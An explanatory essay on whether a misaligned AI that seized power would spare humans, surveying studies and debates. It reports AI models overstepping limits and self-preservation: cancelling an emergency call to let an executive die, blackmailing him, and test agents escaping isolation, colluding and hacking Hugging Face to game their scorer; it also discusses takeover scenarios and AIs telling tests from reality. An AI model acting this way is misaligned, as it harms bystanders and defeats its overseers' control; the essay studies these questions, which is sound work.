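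Even a coherent preference may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. In 8,400 pairs of texts, judges who didn't know the outcomes preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

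When Zhou and Ackerman told the models how important it was to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 77 per cent of the time, so the models could have tried harder. When winning would fund something harmful, the models wrote worse, and judges chose that work only 40.5 per cent of the time. So some values seem to affect performance, though Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject. Models' choices may be a better guide than their stated rankings. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

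### When a death would help a model reach its goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In its most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic call to emergency services, although it was instructed to do this only for false alarms. Most models were willing to cancel the call.

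Anthropic's experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a model would kill someone who stood in its way, and the result is bad. But the scenario combined a threat of replacement with a goal that the executive opposed, and it left the models few other ways to act. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was very contrived and knew of no similar case in real use.

It is also hard to tell which way the artificiality biases the result. A model might cancel the call because the story seems to lead there, or it might behave better than usual because it suspects a test. In a related scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

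METR, the organisation where Cotra works, gives little weight to staged demonstrations of this kind. It concluded in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their own authority to finish the task or make it look finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

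### Paying to spare a bystander

The executive's death would have served the model's goal, whereas people who died as a side effect of industry would just be in the way. A farming game comes closer to that second situation. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models each drive two tractors to bring in a corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel, or go around it, usually using 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Hitting a rock used 10 units, and the models almost never hit one, so they understood the controls and how much fuel each choice would use.

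One version of the instructions said that the team's score would depend partly on its morality, but did not define morality. Given those instructions, the models drove over the animal in between 0.4 per cent (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 98.8 per cent (GPT-4o mini) of encounters. Terra also brought in the best harvest, so sparing the animals interfered very little with the goal. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the references to morality, every model drove over at least 84 per cent of the animals.

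About 22 per cent of the detours used no extra fuel. If that share was the same in the runs without the moral instruction, a model that took every such detour would have killed at most 78 per cent of the animals. Every model killed more, so on that assumption each drove over some animals it could have avoided without using extra fuel. Even a very slight preference for sparing animals should have been enough to prevent those deaths. Perhaps the models had no such preference, or perhaps they had one but didn't apply it because the instructions didn't mention sparing animals.

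The moral instruction's effect was also easy to weaken. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share from 3 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4 to 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

All nine models killed wild animals in the game more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were protecting property more than showing compassion. The finding may not apply to people, because these were animals in a game, real farmers also run over mice, and a model that kills a boar might still stop for a child.

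*SEAM* (2026) tests agents on hazards to people, such as allergies, drug interactions and dangers to children. In each case the agent can notice the danger only by combining two harmless-looking facts. The main finding, given in the subtitle, is that the agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". The people are fictional, but the tasks are much more ordinary than a scenario set in a locked server room.

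Many evaluations score only whether an agent completed its task, so they would miss harm to other useful work on the same machine. *ClashBench* (2026) checks whether the agent succeeded by interfering with that work.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. METR investigated with Redwood Research, and Cotra and Greenblatt were two of the three investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them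 joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass their test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected an automated scorer to disqualify them for getting the answers in the wrong way, so they looked for information about the scorer. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. The AI classified 97 as interested in the scorer, and about 60 as mainly motivated by that interest. Around 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

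Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this very rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to private data, and the agent that had suggested the plan dropped it. A few considered warning humans, but none did.

This looks much like harm through indifference. METR's findings give no sign that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face, and the agents treated it as a place where they might find something useful. However, an agent that placed no value on outsiders would have had no ethical doubts to set aside. An agent that cared a little about outsiders, but far more about passing, would also have joined the attack. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the agents were indifferent or cared slightly, or how they would act if somebody's life were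 at stake.

The test itself explains part of what happened. It told the agents to hack, and readers discussing the *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong pointed out that an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. An agent given one of these could pass only by cheating. Agents also followed each other's example, and one justified continuing partly because its peers were already doing it. With fair tasks and no contact between agents, the attack might never have happened. But METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

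The agents did show concern for one another. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and that many helped their "peers" with no particular benefit to themselves. They may have been imitating human teamwork, or treating the group's success as a version of their own goal. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that concern learned from people will protect people, because the agents applied it to other AIs while breaking into a company run by humans.

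The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes by agents trying to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

The conclusions about motive are provisional. The investigation covered one week of activity, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it noted otherwise.

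### From present models to later ones

If a model never chose someone's death in 10,000 tests, a standard statistical rule would let one be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar situations. But a model that controlled the world would be in a different situation, because nobody could stop it and it would no longer have to obey the people whose instructions reminded it to be moral. No experiment can safely reproduce this, and a model that was only led to believe it had such power might still suspect a test.

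Extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones doesn't solve the problem either. *HarvestBench* found no clear relation between how capable models were and how readily they killed animals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to future changes in their own values. If a later model has bad values, that opposition would make them harder to correct.

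Carlsmith thinks some people update their views on AI only in response to bad news. In a December 2025 talk, he argued that anyone who became more worried about AI because of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, should become less worried when later assistants behave reasonably.

That is a fair general point about evidence, but it concerns assistants that people can still correct. Carlsmith himself calls it a "dicey game" to give any human or AI unlimited power.

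The hopeful reading of the experiments is that models have absorbed real concern for others from human text and will keep it. In *HarvestBench*, merely mentioning morality led most models to spare nearly every animal, although nobody told them that the animals mattered. Models also put less effort into work that would fund something harmful. Reasoning seems to help, and more capable successors will presumably do more of it. Reasoning made models' preferences more consistent and led them to value different lives more equally, and models in *HarvestBench* killed more animals when it was turned off.

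On the other reading, the concern is shallow, and models mostly adopt whatever standards their instructions and surroundings suggest. This explains why removing the mention of morality had such a large effect, and why four lines about a tractor could partly undo it. The Hugging Face agents are also evidence against relying on reasoning, because they reasoned at length, noticed the ethical problem and usually found a justification for carrying on.

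The second reading fits the behaviour of present agents better, though later training might still make the concern more robust. Even weak concern could keep people alive after a takeover, but the AI would have to act on it without being prompted. *HarvestBench* suggests that present models often lack even that much concern for animals. A more relevant test would be a version of the game with people in the tractor's path, no penalty for detours and no mention of morality.

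## Payment from outside: aliens, other universes and simulations

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists several groups that might make such an offer, including aliens the AI meets later and civilisations it will never meet. He thinks it would be enough for a tiny fraction of them to do so, because keeping people alive probably takes less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

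### Alien buyers

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes what Yudkowsky and Soares consider the most plausible story in which humanity goes on living after a takeover. The AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sends out probes to harvest other stars. The probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard as a happy ending.

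A reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want a human zoo. The reader then suggested that there may be many alien civilisations, so some might want one even if most don't. The AI would have a reason to keep humans alive as long as it thought it might one day meet a buyer.

The AI might have to wait a long time for payment from aliens. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were common enough to be closer, some would already have conquered Earth. If they and the AI both set out now at almost the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by even 0.0001 per cent a year would value that payment at practically nothing.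 A more patient AI would still have to guess, before it killed anybody, what the aliens might want to buy 50 million years later.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, where each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. Suppose a distant civilisation solved alignment and now controls many galaxies. With the help of its own AIs, it works out what kinds of misaligned AI other civilisations would build and how each would treat its makers. If it predicts that an AI that values paperclips would spare its makers, it produces some paperclips on that AI's behalf, and none otherwise.

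The AI never sees these paperclips. But if it wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere, and can work out how the civilisation behaves, it has a reason to spare its makers.

Both sides can gain because they value resources differently. An AI that values every planet equally would give up one planet here to get ten elsewhere. Many people would give up those ten planets, out of billions, because they would care more about saving everyone on another Earth.

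The payers might live in a distant part of a very large universe or in another "Everett branch". In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of a quantum event happens in a separate branch. Some branches that split from ours recently could contain the same people, who had better luck with their AI.

Soares, who criticised hopes of this kind in a 2022 essay on decision theory, accepts that such trades are possible in principle but stresses that the payment must depend on what the AI does. A selfish agent gains nothing by cooperating with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will do the same thing anyway. He thinks people today are too much like the rock to bargain with an AI they are about to release, since they can't tell an AI that would keep its word from one that is pretending. A civilisation with superintelligent help might be able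 to tell the difference.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

In acausal trade, each side has to predict a fairly specific partner. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires less detailed knowledge. It starts from a puzzle about twins, an example in *Decisions are not about changing the world*.

Imagine that you and an exact copy of you are in separate rooms. Each of you can either take $1 or have $10 sent to the other. Whatever your copy does, taking the money leaves you $1 richer than giving. Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes, so it recommends taking. But your copy reasons exactly as you do, so you can expect to end up with $10 if you give and $1 if you take. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what you should expect to be true if you choose it, so it recommends giving.

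The argument can survive if the other person only resembles you. Let r be how much more likely they are to give if you give than if you take. Giving costs you c, which is $1 here, and brings the other person b, which is $10. You should give if:

r × b > c

In this example, r has to be more than 10 per cent.

Suppose the universe is so large that it contains many agents who reason somewhat alike but want different things. If the AI on Earth does something that uses few resources and that the others value highly, this is evidence that they are doing the same for what it values. The formula is the same for any number of agents, because each gives a smaller share but there are more of them. Civilisations that care about sparing a species might value it at far more than a billionth of their resources, so even a small r could be enough. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*,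 thinks ECL would give an AI reason to care at least a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to an evolved civilisation.

Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely. The argument's weak point is r. Treutlein notes that two fully specified algorithms are either logically identical or not, and that any degrees of similarity between them come from our uncertainty about them. He could imagine concluding from this that humans never correlate with anything. If the same is true of AIs, r is zero and the argument fails.

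Another problem for human survival is that the agents most likely to reason like a paperclip-loving AI are near-copies of it, which also love paperclips and have no use for living humans. The agents that would want people spared are evolved creatures and the AIs that serve them, and they may reason quite differently.

### The simulation bet

An AI might also worry that it is in a simulation and that somebody is watching how it treats the weak. Matolcsi traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later called it "anthropic capture". Matolcsi's own version works like this:

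1. A civilisation that has solved alignment and spread through space simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI.
2. A misaligned AI takes over in one of these simulations. It is clever enough to win but can't yet tell that its world isn't real.
3. If it leaves people to live freely, and modifies itself so that it can never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets.
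4. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, they stop it. At best, it gets a server to run on.

An AI that takes over in the real world can't rule out that it is in one of these tests. Let p be the probability that it is, R the reward for passing, and C what it gives up by sparing people if its world is real. Both R and C are shares of what the AI could otherwise have. It does better by sparing people if:

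p × R > (1 − p) × C

When p is small, this condition is almost the same as p × R > C. If C is 10⁻⁹ and R is 10⁻⁶, the AI gains by sparing people if p, the chance of a test, is above one in a thousand. The table shows how the result changes.

| Case | Cost of sparing | Reward | Sparing pays if the chance of a test is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten times the reward | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10,000 |
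| A hundredth of the reward | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 11 |
| Uploads count as sparing | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million |
| A month's delay for an AI that discounts at 1 per cent a year | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9 per cent |

So the bet could persuade a patient AI to spare humans even if the AI thought it was very unlikely to be in a test, but it would rarely persuade an impatient one. Like slight concern for humans, the bet does little to prevent killing during the takeover, as Matolcsi accepts.

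The simulators could try to raise p by running more tests, but they would have to pay every AI that passed. Suppose a share s of civilisations like ours solve alignment, and each of these spends a share B of its resources on rewards. If they all control similar amounts of space, an AI that simply wants as many resources as possible should spare people if:

s × B > (1 − s) × C

For a given total prize, the number of tests makes no difference to this AI, because a thousand small prizes are worth the same to it as one prize a thousand times larger. Several critics made a similar point and called the simulations a distraction from what is really a trade. Matolcsi accepts this for AIs that reason about such trades as his critics do, but he would still run many tests in case the real AI responds only when it thinks it is probably in a simulation.

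Other simulators might want different things. Soares asks why they would reward kindness to humans and not, for example, filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that an AI that found itself on Earth just before superintelligence arrived would naturally suspect that its simulators were descendants of a civilisation like ours, who would have an obvious reason to simulate that moment. This seems plausible, but nobody knows who else might run simulations. Simulators who don't care about humans wouldn't much change the AI's reason to spare us, because it could make corkscrews and spare people too. If some simulators rewarded AIs for killing their makers, those rewards would offset the ones we offered for sparing humans.

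### Whether enough civilisations could pay

If saving one civilisation takes 10⁻⁹ of a successful civilisation's resources, the formula gives the share that each successful civilisation would have to use to save all the others. If one in ten succeeds, that share is about one part in 110 million. It rises to a thousandth if one in a million succeeds, and to everything the civilisation has if only one in a billion does.

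Soares suspects that success may be even rarer than that. A 20 per cent chance of success, he notes, doesn't mean that 20 per cent of the branches starting from today succeed. A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has might give her an even chance of living, although one disease kills almost everyone and the other almost nobody. Similarly, humanity's fate may already be nearly certain, even though we don't know what it is. If success required 75 more quantum coincidences, each with even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed. That is roughly the number of stars within reach, so even if the survivors gave up everything they had, they could buy each failed branch only about one star.

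Matolcsi replies that the payers could come from branches that split off 200 years ago rather than today, or from any civilisation similar enough to ours to have the same idea. A commenter on his essay argued that quantum chance determines who is born, so if one safety researcher's existence lowers the risk of a takeover by even one in ten billion, the chance of success in branches that split off a few decades ago must be at least about that high. That is vastly higher than Soares's figure. But at one in ten billion, the survivors could pay for at most six months' delay, even if they spent everything they had.

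Soares agreed that the odds improve as one goes further back, but he thought distant cousins would have many more doomed populations to worry about and so less reason to choose ours. They would also have trouble telling civilisations that had really existed and died from merely possible ones.

Matolcsi then proposed a bet, and while they worked out its terms, he persuaded Soares that this last objection was wrong. A successful civilisation could watch for real creatures in its own part of space who were about to build a misaligned AI, and use them as its test. Soares also conceded that the share of aliens who would pay as part of a bargain isn't vanishingly small. But he thinks the scheme then amounts to aliens buying people from a nearby AI. Such aliens might act on a whim instead of honouring a bargain, so he expects any future we got from them to be weird rather than nice.

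### Whether they would want to

Even a rich civilisation may have better uses for its resources than paying an AI to spare humans. Soares argues that if it wants more happy lives to exist, it can create them in its own territory for less than it would have to pay an AI elsewhere to spare some. He also thinks one big universe could be more than twice as good as two small ones. A reader of Greenblatt's notes similarly objects that aliens would pay to save humans only if the death of humans in particular would sadden them in a way that a trillion happy beings somewhere else couldn't make up for.

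Matolcsi agrees that this is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximise total happiness. He would pay because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he expects many others to feel the same. Not everyone would have to pay. If the eight billion people alive today each received an equal share of the reachable universe, 80 of them would together own a hundred-millionth of it, which would cover the cost if at least about one civilisation in 11 succeeded.

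We can be less sure that people would keep this promise once they were safe. One critic compares it to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books, which he ignores as an adult. Matolcsi answers that an adult might well honour a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. That is a fair answer if people's values stay much the same, but someone who had become a strict utilitarian after a million years might regard even a hundred-millionth as a great many lives to give up for an old promise. The simulations also raise a moral problem, because the people in them might suffer during the takeover. Matolcsi would prefer to fill them with actors or unconscious replicas, or else give the simulated people a good afterlife.

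Greenblatt nevertheless considers it very likely that some powerful beings care about things like human survival, even if alignment is very hard. His reader is much more doubtful, giving about a 1 per cent chance that trade with successful humans in other branches would make an AI care, and 5 to 10 per cent for all kinds of trade with aliens together. Neither supports these estimates with a calculation, and they disagree mainly about what distant minds would want.

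### Whether the AI would listen

An offer protects people only if it changes the AI's decision. Greenblatt notes that the AI would have to care about at least some of these mechanisms, and that this isn't obvious. An AI that follows causal decision theory has no reason to take part in ECL or acausal trade, because its actions can't cause anything in another universe. The simulation bet could still work on it, because if it is in a simulation, its behaviour causes the simulators to reward it. An AI that cares only about what happens in its own universe might be influenced only by ordinary trade with aliens.

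*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is right, since the cases where decision theories disagree depend on exactly how one words the question. If so, even a very intelligent AI might not arrive at the theory that would save us.

An AI easily moved by simulation arguments could be a poor protector. Critics of Matolcsi point out that anyone with enough computing power could promise it rewards, so it might give away everything it owned to whoever argued best. He replies that humanity's descendants could be the first simulators it thinks of, so it might protect people before it heard from anyone else. An AI could also dismiss simulation arguments altogether. Matolcsi notes that some people are very shrewd in politics but would never give up something real because of such an argument.

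Soares expects an AI to recognise the real world when it gets there. Reality has far more computing power than any simulation humans could run today, and it would be very hard to fake how a global stock market reacts to a superintelligence's trades. Matolcsi agrees about present-day simulators, but he thinks a civilisation that controlled galaxies could fool a young AI, if necessary by surrounding a real planet with fake stars. An AI that waited until it was sure whether it was in a simulation would fail the test before it found out.

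In acausal trade, by contrast, an AI could keep people alive while it worked out whether anyone would reward it for this, and kill them if not. One participant in the discussion pointed out that killing them later wouldn't gain the AI much, because sparing people would set it back most early on, when they are in the way of its initial rapid growth. Another worried that the AI wouldn't yet be good at predicting distant minds, so it would have to decide whether to spare people before it knew much about who might reward it.

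### Paying for people or for their records

A buyer might accept brain scans instead of living people. Suppose a usable scan took up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), which is only a guess. At the density researchers have reached when storing data in DNA, scans of all eight billion people would weigh about 40 tonnes. The AI could store them using very few resources and sell as many copies as it liked. Unless its customers cared whether people had gone on living after being scanned, it would have no reason to keep the originals alive.

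This could happen under the rewards Matolcsi proposes. He would give ten planets to an AI that left humans alone, and two to one that killed everyone physically but ran them as uploads. Suppose the full reward is a millionth of the AI's resources, so the reward for uploads is a fifth of that. If the AI thinks the chance that it is being tested is above about one in 800, it does best by leaving people alone. If it thinks the chance is between one in 200,000 and about one in 800, it does best by scanning everyone and destroying their bodies.

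The simulators could close this gap by not rewarding the AI for keeping uploads, but then an AI that thought it was probably not being tested would have no reason to keep even the uploads. Whether people would survive in a stored record that nobody ran is a separate question.

### Threats

If outsiders would pay to keep humans safe, an AI that learned this could hold humans hostage and threaten to hurt them unless somebody paid. Greenblatt also considers that another system might pay the AI on Earth to carry out a threat against humans. He thinks active motives to kill people are unlikely overall, but that threats could lead to outcomes worse than death.

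A threat uses the same reasoning as a trade, since each side acts on its prediction of the other. They differ in what happens if the AI gets nothing in return. An AI that would have used people's land anyway is offering a trade when it agrees to leave the land alone in exchange for something. It is making a threat if it would torture people only to pressure someone who cares about them.

Soares argues that sensible agents refuse to give in to threats, because an agent that gives in can expect more threats. If those who care about humans have that policy and everyone can predict it, nobody gains by taking hostages. But they would have to keep refusing even when the threat was real and they could see people suffering.

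Matolcsi tries to keep his own offer from becoming a threat. He wouldn't torture an AI that failed the test, and he wants every AI in the simulations to end up glad that it existed. Soares thinks an AI that cares mainly about its own experiences would still see the simulations as a threat and ignore them.

The danger of blackmail also makes payment less likely. One commenter warned Matolcsi not to commit firmly to any such scheme, because acausal trade could be "really scary". Matolcsi agreed that nobody should promise specific actions until people know how to deal with blackmail. He now promises only that he will support something like his plan if no serious new objection turns up, which gives an AI weaker evidence that anyone will pay.

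Stored records would be vulnerable for much longer than living people. Once an AI has a scan of someone, it can sell copies to cruel buyers as well as kind ones. Soares expects a great many entities to bid for human minds after a takeover, and thinks our friends would be "few and far between among them".

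## Estimates of deaths and extinction after a takeover

Greenblatt thinks an AI would be more likely to spare people in exchange for something than out of kindness. In his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill, on average, about 50 per cent of the people now alive. That average combines a chance of about 25 per cent that humans go extinct with an average death toll of about 35 per cent if they don't.

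Both figures assume that a takeover has happened. If the chance of a takeover were 20 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of extinction after one would mean a 5 per cent chance overall.

### What others expect

Christiano had reached a similar figure two years earlier, in a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He gave no figure for extinction, and a takeover that killed two billion people would leave about six billion alive. Elsewhere he put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that one would kill most humans within ten years of powerful AI at 11 per cent. Together these imply a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill most humans, or somewhat more if some of the takeovers come after those ten years. He warned that he might say 33 per cent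 one day and 66 per cent another.

A more detailed estimate in the same discussion was almost certainly Greenblatt's, since its reasoning closely matches his later notes. It gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that nobody would survive in that case. The chance of extinction was therefore 33 per cent. He later revised the estimate to a 40 per cent chance that more than half of people die and a 20 per cent chance that more than 99 per cent do. If two-thirds of those worst cases still left nobody alive, the chance of extinction would be about 13 per cent. The 25 per cent in the 2025 notes falls between these two earlier figures and probably comes from the same person, so it is probably not independent support for them.

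Levin, replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects about 89 per cent of people to die if there is a takeover, a much higher figure than Greenblatt's. He doubts that every misaligned AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people. A surprising result in physics, for example, might overturn an AI's understanding of the world and lead it to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself.

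Levin starts with three outcomes, without assuming a takeover. He gives a 29 per cent chance that humans go extinct or that only a tiny fraction live on in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 per cent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. His 89 per cent seems to come from counting only the first 37 per cent of cases as takeovers, and assuming that the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average:

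(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89

This average leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 20 of the remaining 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 33/57, or about 58 per cent, close to Greenblatt's figure. Levin may think they are very unlikely, but much of his disagreement with Greenblatt could be about how often they would happen.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with methods like today's. Their claim doesn't assume a takeover, so it also depends on their confidence that the AI would take over. Soares wrote in 2023 that every plausible future he saw for humanity involved something he would count "pretty squarely" as death. He doesn't rule out an AI selling copies of people to aliens, but in a reply to Greenblatt's notes he called such outcomes too exotic,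 and too much like death, to be worth a caveat when warning people of the basic danger.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Takeover | 50 per cent of people on average | 25 per cent |
| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover | About a 50 per cent chance that billions die | No figure |
| Earlier estimate, as revised | Takeover | 40 per cent chance that over half die | About 13 per cent, at the original ratio |
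| Levin, 2026 | Takeover | 89 per cent of people on average | At most 78 per cent, by the same division |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superintelligence built with present methods | Nearly certain that everyone dies | Nearly certain |

Polls provide very little evidence about deaths and extinction after a takeover. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, asked about outcomes if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), without assuming a takeover. Twelve people estimated the probability of a mass loss of life, and their median was 15 per cent. The median for humans losing control without mass deaths was also 15 per cent, but only five to seven people answered that question.

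If mass deaths happened only in takeovers, those two medians would imply that half of takeovers kill a great many people, which is close to what Christiano expects. One respondent's answers of 15 and 60 per cent would imply only a quarter. With so few answers, the agreement with Christiano could easily be chance. Most of the voters were also readers of one forum, where many had probably already seen his arguments.

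The same poll asked for the mildest outcome that people would call doom. The options ranged from mass suffering, through a thousand people living in a space station forever, to a future in which everyone gets much richer but inequality grows. Of the 21 who answered, about 80 per cent didn't count a loss of human control as doom. A high "P(doom)" from one of those respondents would therefore mean something different from a high figure from someone who did count it. The organiser pointed out that an earlier survey of thousands of AI experts hadn't separated extinction from disempowerment either, so it can't show how likely those experts thought people were to survive a takeover.

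### Who counts as dead, and by when

If an AI replaced people's bodies with running copies who were content with the result, Greenblatt would count nobody as dead and Soares would count everybody. If something like this happened in 30 of every 100 takeovers, then under Soares's definition it could add up to 30 percentage points to the average share of people killed, and under Greenblatt's it would add nothing. The earlier estimate in the comments didn't count people as killed if an AI froze their brains and revived them later.

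Greenblatt doesn't think the treatment of uploads makes much difference to his estimates. He expects an AI that wanted to help people to respect their wish to keep their bodies, because this would delay it only slightly more than scanning them would. One reader thought stored copies were much more likely than living survivors, and Greenblatt suspected that this forecast depended on whether such copies counted as dead. The reader was willing to accept either answer, and mainly doubted that aliens would want for us what living people want for themselves. Greenblatt agrees that an upload counts as dead if nobody ever runs it, but he thinks an AI with any motive to run the copies would do so, since running a few would use very few resources.

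Time limits cause a different problem. The earlier estimate explicitly doesn't count it as killing if an AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan but prevents any more births. Greenblatt's 2025 definition would count this as extinction, because the takeover would cause every human to be dead within 300 years. But if an AI took 400 years to drive the last people out of their refuges, his definition would not count that as extinction.

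The LessWrong post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* offers a guess that even a fairly gentle transition to superintelligence would lead to most biological humans dying within about 10 to 80 years. It uses a much looser definition of dying, which includes people dying out, uploads whose consent is doubtful, and people who have to leave their humanity behind sooner than they would like. Over 80 years, old age alone would kill most people now alive. The forecast is therefore mainly about whether biological humans would be replaced, and it isn't comparable to an estimate of how many people a takeover would kill.

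### Rebuilding Greenblatt's figures

Greenblatt attributes most of the risk of extinction to industrial growth. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from kindness or because they would get something in return. He starts with a 20 per cent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. He lowers this to about 15 per cent because he sees a 30 per cent chance that they would care much more strongly, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources.

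The chance that the AIs have a motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. Greenblatt reduces the remaining 28 per cent to 25 per cent because some AIs might not want to grow quickly. That 25 per cent consists of a 15 per cent chance that industry kills everyone and a 10 per cent chance that it kills a large share of people but not all.

He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because AIs might actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition. The struggle for power adds another 5 per cent if industry hasn't already killed everyone. Humanity avoids extinction only if it escapes all three dangers, so if they are independent the chance of extinction is:

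1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22

Simply adding the three figures gives 24 per cent. Greenblatt rounds the result to about 25 per cent, and expected deaths are then:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The 35 per cent in this formula is the average share of people who die when some survive. He doesn't show how he got it, but it fits his other figures. Industrial deaths short of extinction come to about 14 per cent of people across all takeovers, or about 16 per cent if we exclude takeovers in which industry kills everyone. The struggle for power kills about 21 per cent of people when it doesn't kill everyone, and active motives might account for another 3 per cent. If each cause strikes people independently, the share who survive is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64 per cent, so about 36 per cent die.

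Greenblatt later raised his estimates of the risk from industry in a comment under the notes. He put the chance that it would kill more than half of humanity at about 35 per cent, and the chance that it would cause something close to extinction at about 25 per cent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty over what should count as extinction. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula then gives a 32 per cent chance of extinction and an average death toll of about 56 per cent of humanity.

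### The input that decides the answer

A reader of the notes on Redwood Research's site put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, compared with Greenblatt's 85 per cent. The reader gave only about a 1 per cent chance that the AI would pick up such concern in training. If developers had managed to make an AI care about humans in a way that lasted after it became superintelligent, the reader argued, it probably wouldn't have taken over. The reader thought traces of such concern would nearly always go wrong, for example by leading the AI to simulate crude copies of people who praised it all day.

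To see what this does to Greenblatt's result, one has to decide how often an AI with no motive would leave survivors. He starts from the premise that if AIs had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die. His 15 per cent chance of extinction from industry is also exactly the chance he gives that the AIs have no such motive. He doesn't derive one from the other, and the match may be an accident, but it suggests a simple rule. If m is the chance that they have a motive, industry causes extinction with probability 1 − m, and the total chance of extinction is:

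1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95 = 1 − 0.912m

The table shows how the result changes with m. The last column keeps Greenblatt's figure of 35 per cent for deaths when some people survive.

| Chance of a motive | Whose figure | Extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | Greenblatt, in the notes | 22 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 62.5 per cent | A LessWrong reader's upper limits for kindness and trade | 43 per cent | 63 per cent |
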